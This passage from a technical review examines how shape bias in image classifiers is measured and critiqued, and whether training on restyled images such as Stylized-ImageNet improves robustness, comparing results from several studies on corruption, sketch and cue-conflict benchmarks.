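$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape class and the texture class. Answers that match neither do not enter the formula. Suppose three models classify the same 100 cue-conflict images:

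| Model | Shape class | Texture class | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80% |
| C | 72 | 18 | 10 | 80% |

Models B and C have the same shape bias, although B gets the shape right in only 20 images and C in 72. Model B is no better than A at recognising shapes. Its shape bias is higher than A's only because it has almost stopped recognising textures.

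The omitted answers can be numerous. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 gave the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. About 40% of its answers matched neither, so its shape bias of 19.5% was calculated from only the other 60%. When they applied an edge filter to some of the training images, shape bias rose to 24.8%, mostly because texture answers fell by 9.5 percentage points, while shape answers rose by only 1.1.

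Shape bias can rise without any change to the model. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images before giving them to a version of CLIP. CLIP's shape bias was 60% without blur and rose steadily as the blur got stronger. This offers a simple explanation for the 99% shape bias of Imagen, an image generator that earlier researchers had used as a classifier. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture much as blurring does.

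A more direct test of shape would require a model to recognise how the parts of an object fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square patches in two arrangements, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognises both. Across 86 models, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on restyled images raised shape bias but did little to improve the anagram score. Two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracies, about 75% and 76%, solved 78% and 24% of the pairs respectively.

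### Are the images a fair contest?

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture cue in cue-conflict images also carries colour and pieces of shape. In one image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs, parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that answers "chair" may be recognising those parts rather than their texture.

They also point out that restyling fills the background with texture as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so an elephant texture that covers all of it has an advantage over a cat shape that occupies the middle. A control experiment in the 2018 study gives this objection some support. When Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to fit inside silhouettes on a white background, the networks' texture bias was weaker. But those images also have unusually sharp outlines, so the change of background may not be the only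 reason.

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the icons on the answer screen biased people towards shape. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the cue-conflict experiment with written labels, so the size of the effect is unknown. The icons could hardly explain the whole difference between 95.9% and 22.1%.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People's strong shape bias may therefore partly reflect difficulty identifying textures, in addition to any preference for shape.

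Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring, which considers only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ignores the rest. If an image has the shape of a cat and a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a correct shape answer. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture with the full list, and 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the restricted list. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted list, so the restricted list makes the networks look less biased towards texture.

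### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy drops. They tested networks and twenty people on 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 classes, in five versions: the original, a greyscale copy, one smoothed with the bilateral filter to remove texture, and two with shuffled patches to disrupt shape. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole object but leaves large parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel.

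The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

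Shuffling the pieces of an image cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by 72%, even though each piece kept its texture, which suggests that the network did not recognise objects by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the difference in their results shows that training matters a great deal. Part of the improvement from modern training could be familiarity, because such training often erases or swaps pieces of images, which resembles shuffling.

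Shuffling also creates straight lines where the pieces meet, and these may lower a network's accuracy even if it doesn't rely on the object's shape. To control partly for this, Burgert and colleagues drew the same lines over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. The lines therefore reduce accuracy a lot, but they cause far from all of the drop.

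Burgert and colleagues used the same method to test ResNet-50 models trained on five medical and five satellite image collections. The medical models depended heavily on colour, except with chest X-rays, which are already grey, and the satellite models depended heavily on texture. Disrupting shape did less harm in both fields than it did with everyday photographs.

The network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it relied unusually little on local shape for zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls. A model's texture bias therefore depends partly on what it has to recognise.

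### Do blurring and shuffling answer the same question?

Cue conflict measures which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, while removing a cue measures how much the model needs it when they agree. A classifier that can recognise a cat from either its fur or its outline, but always follows the fur when the two conflict, would have a shape bias of 0%. Yet smoothing the fur would not lower its accuracy, because the outline would still be there, and breaking up the outline would not lower it either. The 22.1% from cue conflict and the 80% and 28% from removing cues can therefore all be correct.

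Comparing the 80% with the 28% raises a separate problem, because a mild filter and a drastic shuffle do not remove equal amounts of information. Even people lost 24% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and only 2% when texture was smoothed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on a common scale. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separate the 16 classes:

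$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between classes}}{\text{scatter within classes}},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If altering the photographs reduces $J$ from 2 to 0.5, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, which removes texture, with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the picture. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. By this measure, the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

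The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the scale. Gaussian blur damages outlines more than the bilateral filter does, and distortion keeps neighbouring parts connected, whereas shuffling separates them. Four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion even at one typical setting for each operation, before any matching. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. The choice of operations may explain much of the disagreement. The index also depends on which measurements go into it, and blur might score as more or less destructive with a different set.

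Comparing people with networks under the same operation is safer, since both see the same damaged pictures. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%. This result does not depend on blur and shuffling being equally strong.

### A benchmark that keeps the cues apart

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict images. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture. The shape images show white contours on black. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object, so they contain none of its outline. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, a much smaller difference than with the cue-conflict images.

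The score uses the rank of the correct class among all of a model's predictions. For $N$ images in which the correct class has rank $r_i$, the sensitivity to a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If the correct class ranks first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Kim and colleagues report sensitivity to shape and texture separately, so a model that is bad at both isn't mistaken for one that is good at shape. For example, when they stored networks' numbers at lower and lower precision, down to 2 bits, the networks' ImageNet accuracy fell. Their preference for shape rose on the cue-conflict images, but their sensitivity to both cues declined on the new images.

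On the new benchmark, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity, so the model showed practically no preference. On the cue-conflict images, its texture preference was 0.77. The two numbers are hard to compare because the new benchmark contains no conflicting cues. It separately tests how well a model recognises shapes, such as the contours of an hourglass, and textures, such as the surface of a strawberry. Its white contours on black are also the unfamiliar kind of image that cue conflict was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing classes that networks can recognise from one cue, and convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right. But a result for hourglasses may not hold for cats, which have both a distinctive shape and distinctive fur.

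### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks can learn shape when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Texture bias is therefore more likely to come from the training photographs and how they are presented than from an inability to learn shape.

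One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a standard training step that cuts out a piece of each photograph and enlarges it. The piece may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop of a cat may show only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "cat". When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

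Changing the look of the training photographs had a larger effect. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the row above, and the last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
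| More frequent changes, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion alone produced most of the improvement on sketches and did not reduce performance on photographs. The training in the last row raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but did not improve performance on sketches. Measuring shape bias is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model on drawings if it needs to recognise them.

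### Changing the preference with a prompt

For models that answer questions in words, shape bias also depends on the question. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 and asked them to choose among the 16 classes. Most of the models chose the shape's class more often than the texture's, with a shape bias between about 53% and 74%. Their vision components kept information about both cues, but in three models that could be examined more closely, the language component put nearly all its confidence in a single answer.

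Prompts that asked for the shape or the texture shifted the results, usually more easily towards texture. With prompts found by an automatic search, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%, while its accuracy hardly changed. The search used the test images, so new images might give a narrower range. Still, this 23-point difference from wording alone is larger than many differences between models, so a published shape bias for such a model is hard to interpret without the prompt.

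### What survives of the original claim

The 2018 study found that when shape and texture conflict in these images, standard ImageNet classifiers of that period usually choose the texture class, while people usually choose the shape class. This finding still holds, and Hermann and colleagues found the same preference for texture in networks they trained themselves. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on the images, the list of permitted answers and the sharpness of the picture.

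Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias of convolutional networks to their training data rather than their design, and later training experiments support this explanation, so the bias is not inherent to these networks. The results also do not show that the networks ignore shape. If they did, shuffling the pieces of a photograph would have reduced their accuracy much less. Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected.

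Researchers have not settled whether image models ordinarily rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer may differ between classes and between ways of removing a cue. If a classifier fails on cartoons, a tester can check whether the loss of texture is enough to cause the failure by smoothing the texture of the original photographs while keeping their colours and outlines. If the classifier still recognises the smoothed photographs, the cartoons' colours, drawn lines or distorted shapes are more likely causes.

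## Training models on restyled images

If a classifier fails on cartoons because it relies on fur, one remedy is to train it on pictures in which fur doesn't indicate the class. Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), the copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is redrawn in the style of a random painting, was made for this purpose. Training on such images makes networks more robust to many kinds of image damage and to some changes of style. Why this training works is less clear, but the reason affects which images are worth making.

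### The first results with Stylized-ImageNet

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on SIN alone, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, but its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. They then trained a network on SIN and photographs together, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on photographs alone.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Corruption error | Object detection |
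|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| SIN | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| SIN and photographs | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| SIN and photographs, then photographs | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Corruption error compares a network's errors on ImageNet-C with AlexNet's. If $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, it is

$$\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},$$

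so lower is better. The last column is a score for locating objects in another photograph collection, where higher is better.

Joint training cut corruption error by 7.4 points but lowered accuracy on photographs by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning then raised that accuracy to slightly above its original level, but corruption error rose again by 4.5 points.

The network trained on SIN alone had a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary network, despite its 81% shape bias. It did better on noise but much worse on some kinds of blur, such as defocus blur, where its error was 88.8 compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, so the network may have learned to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. Joint training lowered the error for defocus blur to 69.6 and beat ordinary training on all 15 corruptions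 except zoom blur and brightness.

#### Did restyling make texture useless?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether restyling had left useful texture in the pictures by using BagNets, which only add up evidence from small patches. They trained and tested each network on the same kind of image. If useful texture had remained, the BagNets should have done nearly as well on SIN as on photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

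| Largest patch the network can use | Photographs | SIN |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The smaller the patch, the more accuracy the network lost, which is strong evidence that local texture is not enough to classify SIN. But the network with 33-pixel patches still classified almost half of the images correctly. A patch of that size can contain an eye or part of a wheel, so a network can classify many SIN images by learning parts of objects rather than whole outlines. This may be why training on restyled images did little to improve results on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, which test how parts fit together.

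#### The extra training

The networks trained on SIN also had more training than the ordinary ResNet-50, which was a standard published network. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Joint training added 45 passes through a collection twice the size of ImageNet, and fine-tuning added 60 more through the photographs.

The 60 extra passes through photographs could explain the 0.59-point gain in accuracy on photographs. They are unlikely to explain the gain in robustness, because they raised corruption error from 69.3 to 73.8.

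### Is shape bias the reason?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb textures but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so a network that relies on shape should cope better. Restyling is also a strong form of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety. A simpler possible explanation is that this variety alone makes a network robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

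Both explanations predict that training on SIN helps. Their predictions differ for edge maps, which also force a network to use shape but all look much alike. In 2021, Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps to test the two explanations against each other. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on six kinds of image from 20 ImageNet classes, including edge maps restyled with paintings and even blends of a restyled edge map and the original photograph.

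One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on its special images and then on a mixture of those images and photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in general accuracy do not complicate the comparison. Corruption accuracy in the table is the average over all of ImageNet-C. The shape and texture columns give the number of answers of each kind on 100 cue-conflict images, and shape bias is calculated from those counts.

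| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| SIN | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then SIN | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps raised shape answers from 11 to 46 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost 3 points. Restyling the same edge maps with paintings raised that accuracy by nearly 10 points. The blended images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles cause the gain in robustness. They suggest that the best training images vary widely in appearance but still resemble natural photographs.

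#### Two possible objections

One objection is that the ranking of networks by shape bias depends on the measure. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, which puts the edge-map network above the SIN network. The usual formula reverses that order and gives SIN the highest shape bias in the table. But this formula still does not support the shape explanation, because the network trained on blended images had a shape bias of only 63% and did best on corruptions, while the edge-map network had 75% and did worst.

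The other objection concerns the training. In the mixed stage, Mummadi and colleagues gave errors on edge maps, plain or restyled, only a hundredth of the weight of errors on photographs:

$$L=L_{\text{photographs}}+0.01\,L_{\text{edge maps}}$$

Edge maps had a small weight because a larger one lowered accuracy on photographs. SIN images had full weight, which may partly explain why SIN did better than restyled edge maps. But plain and restyled edge maps had the same weight and the same number of passes, so neither weight nor passes can explain the 10-point difference between them. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, and it supports varied appearance as the cause.

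#### Photographs as style images

If variety is what matters, the styles need not come from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues also restyled photographs with other photographs from the same 20 classes, and this worked nearly as well. Training on a teapot with the colours and textures of a mushroom, for example, stops the network from relying on how teapots usually look.

#### What 20 classes leave open

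The 20 classes include a teapot, a scorpion and a sports car, which are easy to tell apart by shape. Many classes in the full ImageNet list differ mainly in coat or plumage, so training that discourages the use of texture could do more harm there. The main experiment also used only about 26,000 training images.

Mummadi and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on a larger scale. With 200 classes, accuracy on corrupted images was 35.8% after training on photographs, 52.4% after SIN and 47.7% after edge maps followed by SIN, although the network trained on edge maps and then SIN gave the most shape answers. With 20 classes and three other networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2), SIN raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16 to 20 points, while edge maps lowered it slightly in all three. The blended images did no better than SIN in these networks, so their small lead in the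 table may not hold generally. None of these experiments used all 1,000 classes.

Corruptions are also only one kind of test. On edge maps of the validation photographs, the ResNet-18 trained on photographs scored 18.5%, the one trained on SIN 48.6% and the one trained on edge maps 77.9%. The benefit of training on edge maps is unsurprising here, but it means that a training set can be useless against noise and very useful for line drawings. The choice of training images should therefore depend on the changes expected in the images the model will be used on.

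#### Retraining only the normalisation layers

Mummadi and colleagues tested whether training on restyled images teaches a network new features or changes how much it uses the features it already has. They took a network trained on photographs, left all its filters unchanged, and retrained only the scale and shift in its normalisation layers. These are the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of the normalisation formula, and they make each feature map count for more or less.

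Retraining these few numbers on SIN raised accuracy on SIN from 42% to 68%. On 400 cue-conflict images, the number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130. Retraining on blurred photographs raised accuracy on them from 43% to 77%.

These results don't measure robustness, because each network was trained on the kind of image used to test it. They suggest that a network trained on photographs already has filters that respond to shape and still work on blurred images, but that these filters have little effect on its output. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a network's later layers contain more shape information than its output reflects.

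### Does shape bias predict robustness in other models?

Researchers still try to make models more robust to image corruption by raising their shape bias, as in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025). Larger comparisons provide little evidence that this works, but they show a link between shape bias and accuracy on drawings.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Models with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the models not trained on adversarial perturbations, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted and unusually hard photographs, but it had a moderate correlation with average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and SIN. Part of that correlation may come from including SIN, since a few of the models had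 trained on it.

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) found a similar split in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations and tested it on the 17 image sets from the 2021 comparison with people. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the sets with changed styles and fell on the sets of damaged photographs. One of the style sets consists of cue-conflict images, so its scores are bound to rise with the number of shape answers.

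A link with drawings but not with noise makes sense. A line drawing has almost no texture, so a network that relies on texture will fail on it. Noise damages fine contours as well as texture, so a network that relies on those contours may do no better than one that relies on texture.

#### Labelling every pixel

Training on restyled images can also improve robustness in tasks other than naming one object per picture. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, trained networks to label every pixel in street photographs as road, car, person and so on. They divided each photograph into random cells and used AdaIN to give each cell the style of a different painting. With this training, the average score on damaged images rose from 27.1% to 53.9% of the score on undamaged ones for a convolutional network, and from 32.5% to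 57.8% for a transformer.

The convolutional network did best with 16 cells per photograph and gained hardly any robustness from a single style for the whole photograph. The transformer did best with one or four cells. All the networks trained on restyled images lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the loss was small when no more than half of the cells were restyled, and these partly restyled images still gave much of the gain in robustness.

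Hamscher and colleagues also trained networks on photographs smoothed to remove texture but preserve edges. These networks had the highest shape bias but gained little robustness. Their shape bias is somewhat inflated because the test for it used similarly smoothed images. Still, as with edge maps, removing texture raised shape bias but improved robustness less than adding varied textures did.

### Restyling inside the classifier

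A classifier also computes feature maps, so a training procedure can change their means and standard deviations, as AdaIN does, without decoding restyled images or storing them on disk.

Mummadi and colleagues call their version style randomisation. It replaces the statistics of a feature map $x$ with random numbers:

$$\hat x=\hat\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\hat\mu,\qquad \hat\sigma\sim U(0.1,1),\quad \hat\mu\sim U(-1,1)$$

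$U(a,b)$ means that every value between $a$ and $b$ is equally likely. For example, if the random draw gives $\hat\sigma=0.5$ and $\hat\mu=-0.2$, the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the feature map from the AdaIN example become −0.87, −0.42, 0.02 and 0.47. As with AdaIN, their order stays the same, but their mean and standard deviation no longer carry any information about the photograph's style.

An earlier method, style blending, mixes the statistics of two images from the same training batch. If $x'$ is the matching feature map of the other image and $w$ is a random weight between 0 and 1, then

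$$\hat\sigma=w\,\sigma(x)+(1-w)\,\sigma(x'),\qquad \hat\mu=w\,\mu(x)+(1-w)\,\mu(x').$$

Blending can only produce styles between those of two training photographs, whereas randomisation can go beyond them. A network trained on photographs classified 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape with neither method, 82 with blending and 86 with randomisation. For a network trained on edge maps and photographs, the corresponding counts were 155, 166 and 193. The same study found that classifying by shape does not predict accuracy on corrupted images, so these counts are weak evidence that either method makes a network more robust.

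#### Restyled images or restyled features?

In *BiasBed* (2022), Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions, training each one ten times. SagNet, the source of style blending, and pAdaIN, which swaps statistics between images, both work on feature maps. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) describes a method that works on the images themselves, giving one training photograph the texture of another and labelling the result with both classes. For example, an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture is labelled as partly cat and partly elephant.

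| Training of ResNet-50 | Photographs | Edge images | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.8% | 22.6% | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| pAdaIN | 73.2% | 22.3% | 56.6% | 21.4% |
| SagNet | 74.2% | 25.3% | 59.2% | 21.8% |
| Labels for both shape and texture | 74.4% | 30.8% | 60.5% | 27.4% |
| SIN | 55.9% | 58.4% | 70.2% | 25.0% |

The two feature methods gave results close to those of ordinary training. Kalischek and colleagues suspect that shifting and scaling feature maps does not reproduce real variation in texture, and that a trained decoder may be necessary. Their comparison did not include style randomisation, which makes larger changes, so a stronger feature method might still work.

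Training on SIN greatly improved accuracy on edge images and sketches, but lowered it by 18 points on photographs and raised it by only 2 points on ImageNet-R. Labelling both shape and texture looks like a better compromise, since it improved accuracy on all three kinds of art without reducing it on photographs.

Kalischek and colleagues also ran a significance test on the sets that did not resemble any method's training images, and no method was significantly better than ordinary training. The test ranks the methods on each image set and compares their average ranks. SIN's average was mediocre because it came first on edge images but last on a set of unusually hard photographs. The test therefore shows that none of these methods is reliably better across very different kinds of image. The 36-point gain on edge images is still unlikely to be due to chance, as scores there varied by only about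 3 points between runs.

### A recipe that combines restyling with other augmentation

Later work treats restyling as one augmentation among several. Siedel and colleagues combined it with images from a diffusion model and with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour, at a random strength. They worked with small images, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their recipe for each pass through the training set is as follows:

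1. Replace about half of the photographs with synthetic images of the same classes, keeping the total number the same.
2. Choose some of the images at random for restyling, with a larger share of the synthetic images than of the photographs.
3. Restyle each chosen image with AdaIN, using a random painting from a pool of 1,000. Set $\alpha$ to 1 for photographs, and to a random value between 0.1 and 1 for synthetic images.
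4. Apply TrivialAugment to all the photographs, including the restyled ones. For synthetic CIFAR images, apply it only to those without restyling.

On all three collections, the best share of images to restyle was higher for robustness than for accuracy on clean images. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, in which 70% of the training images were synthetic, clean-image accuracy was highest when 40% of the synthetic images were restyled, and robustness was highest when 50% were.

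To explain why synthetic images benefit more from restyling, Siedel and colleagues suggest that diffusion models draw good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, which restyling replaces. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments only show that combining synthetic images with restyling works.

The table shows accuracy with different parts of the recipe. CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C are damaged versions of the test sets, built the same way as ImageNet-C.

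| Added to basic training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% | 48.84% | 24.61% |
| Synthetic images | 80.26% | 51.96% | 33.74% |
| Restyling | 78.94% | 62.27% | 34.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 65.87% | 39.40% |
| Restyling and TrivialAugment | 82.09% | 70.10% | 44.41% |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 82.27% | 67.10% | 45.57% |
| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 48.00% |

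Restyling alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 13 points, but TrivialAugment raised it by 17 and is much simpler. Adding restyling to TrivialAugment raised accuracy by more than 4 further points, with or without synthetic images. Each figure is the best of three runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

Other simple augmentations can achieve a similar gain on CIFAR-100. On the 15 standard corruptions, TrivialAugment combined with added noise and random erasing, which blanks out part of the picture, scored 71.16%, compared with 71.14% for the full recipe. The training noise differed from the test noise, but probably still gave the simple combination an advantage on the noisy images. On TinyImageNet, the full recipe scored higher, at 49.3% compared with 40.3%, though much of that lead comes from the synthetic images.

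#### Augmentations that clash

Adding noise and random erasing to the full recipe raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by about 2 points but slightly lowered it on TinyImageNet-C. Adding Mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy on all three collections, by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C. Mixup averages two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Both work well with other simple augmentations, so this drop was hard to predict, and any new combination needs to be tested. Perhaps a mixture of two images is too hard for a model to learn from when one or both already have the texture of a painting.

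#### Realistic images are not always the best training images

Siedel and colleagues also found that Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, could not identify good training images. For CIFAR-100, the synthetic images were closest to the photographs, with a distance of 3.3, when 10% of them were restyled. The sets that gave the best accuracy and robustness had distances of 9.6 and 13.1.

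The mismatch between FID and performance was larger for networks trained only on synthetic TinyImageNet pictures. FID was lowest with 20% of the pictures restyled, but accuracy peaked at 80% and robustness at 100%. Choosing the training images with the lowest FID would therefore have produced less accurate and less robust networks.

### How to judge a model trained on restyled images

A model trained on restyled images should be tested on styles and renderers that were not used in training. In the comparison by Kalischek and colleagues, training on SIN raised accuracy on SIN's own test images from 7.9% to 53.2%, but raised accuracy on the artworks in ImageNet-R by only 2 points. Restyling the test images with new paintings is not enough, because the same AdaIN decoder would leave the same artefacts in the training and test images. It is better to train on AdaIN images and test on edge maps,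 collected drawings and GAN-generated cartoons.

Generated training images can also leak information about the validation data. Siedel and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on the full CIFAR training sets, including the photographs they had set aside for choosing settings. They warn that this inflated the validation scores and made training with a large share of synthetic images look more effective than it was. Photographs used to choose settings should therefore be kept out of the training data for both the image generator and the classifier.

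Every robustness score should be reported with accuracy on ordinary photographs, especially if the score is a ratio. Suppose one network gets 80% of photographs and 40% of sketches right, and another gets 60% and 36%. The second network keeps a larger share of its accuracy, 60% compared with 50%, but it is worse on both kinds of image. Hamscher and colleagues use this kind of ratio as their robustness score, so part of the increase they found comes from lower accuracy on undamaged photographs.

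The tester also has to train each model several times and decide in advance when to stop training. Scores on unfamiliar styles can change a lot from one pass through the training data to the next. When Kalischek and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, accuracy on edge images averaged 32.6% if they picked the pass that scored best on those images, and 22.6% if they picked the pass that scored best on photographs. A researcher who used the first rule for a new method and the second for its rival could report a 10-point improvement even if the two methods were equally good.

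Restyling is worth using only if it improves accuracy more than simpler augmentation does with the same amount of training. Golpayegani and colleagues found that shifting pictures sideways raised accuracy from 89.1% to 92.2% on photographs, from 43.0% to 46.8% on damaged images and from 28.9% to 33.2% on images with changed styles. But each of their augmented training sets was twice as large as the original, so those networks also took more training steps than the network trained without augmentation.

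Ji, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation* (2026) by giving the ordinary network two copies of every photograph. Compared with that network, restyling only part of each picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 79.2% on a small collection. Restyling one region chosen at random and another chosen for its strong texture raised it to 81.7%. These scores are for ordinary photographs, so they are evidence of less overfitting, not of robustness to new styles.

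Training for the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time. On CIFAR-100, one pass took Siedel and colleagues 18 seconds with basic training and 48 seconds with restyling and TrivialAugment. Over 300 passes, that is an hour and a half compared with four hours, which would be enough for 800 basic passes. They came closest to comparing methods at equal training time with NoisyMix, a combination of simpler augmentations that took 38 seconds per pass. After 600 passes, their recipe with noise and erasing scored 74.9% on the standard corruptions and NoisyMix scored 72.8%. The 2.1-point lead is small, and the recipe's time per pass excludes the time spent training the diffusion model and generating a million synthetic images.
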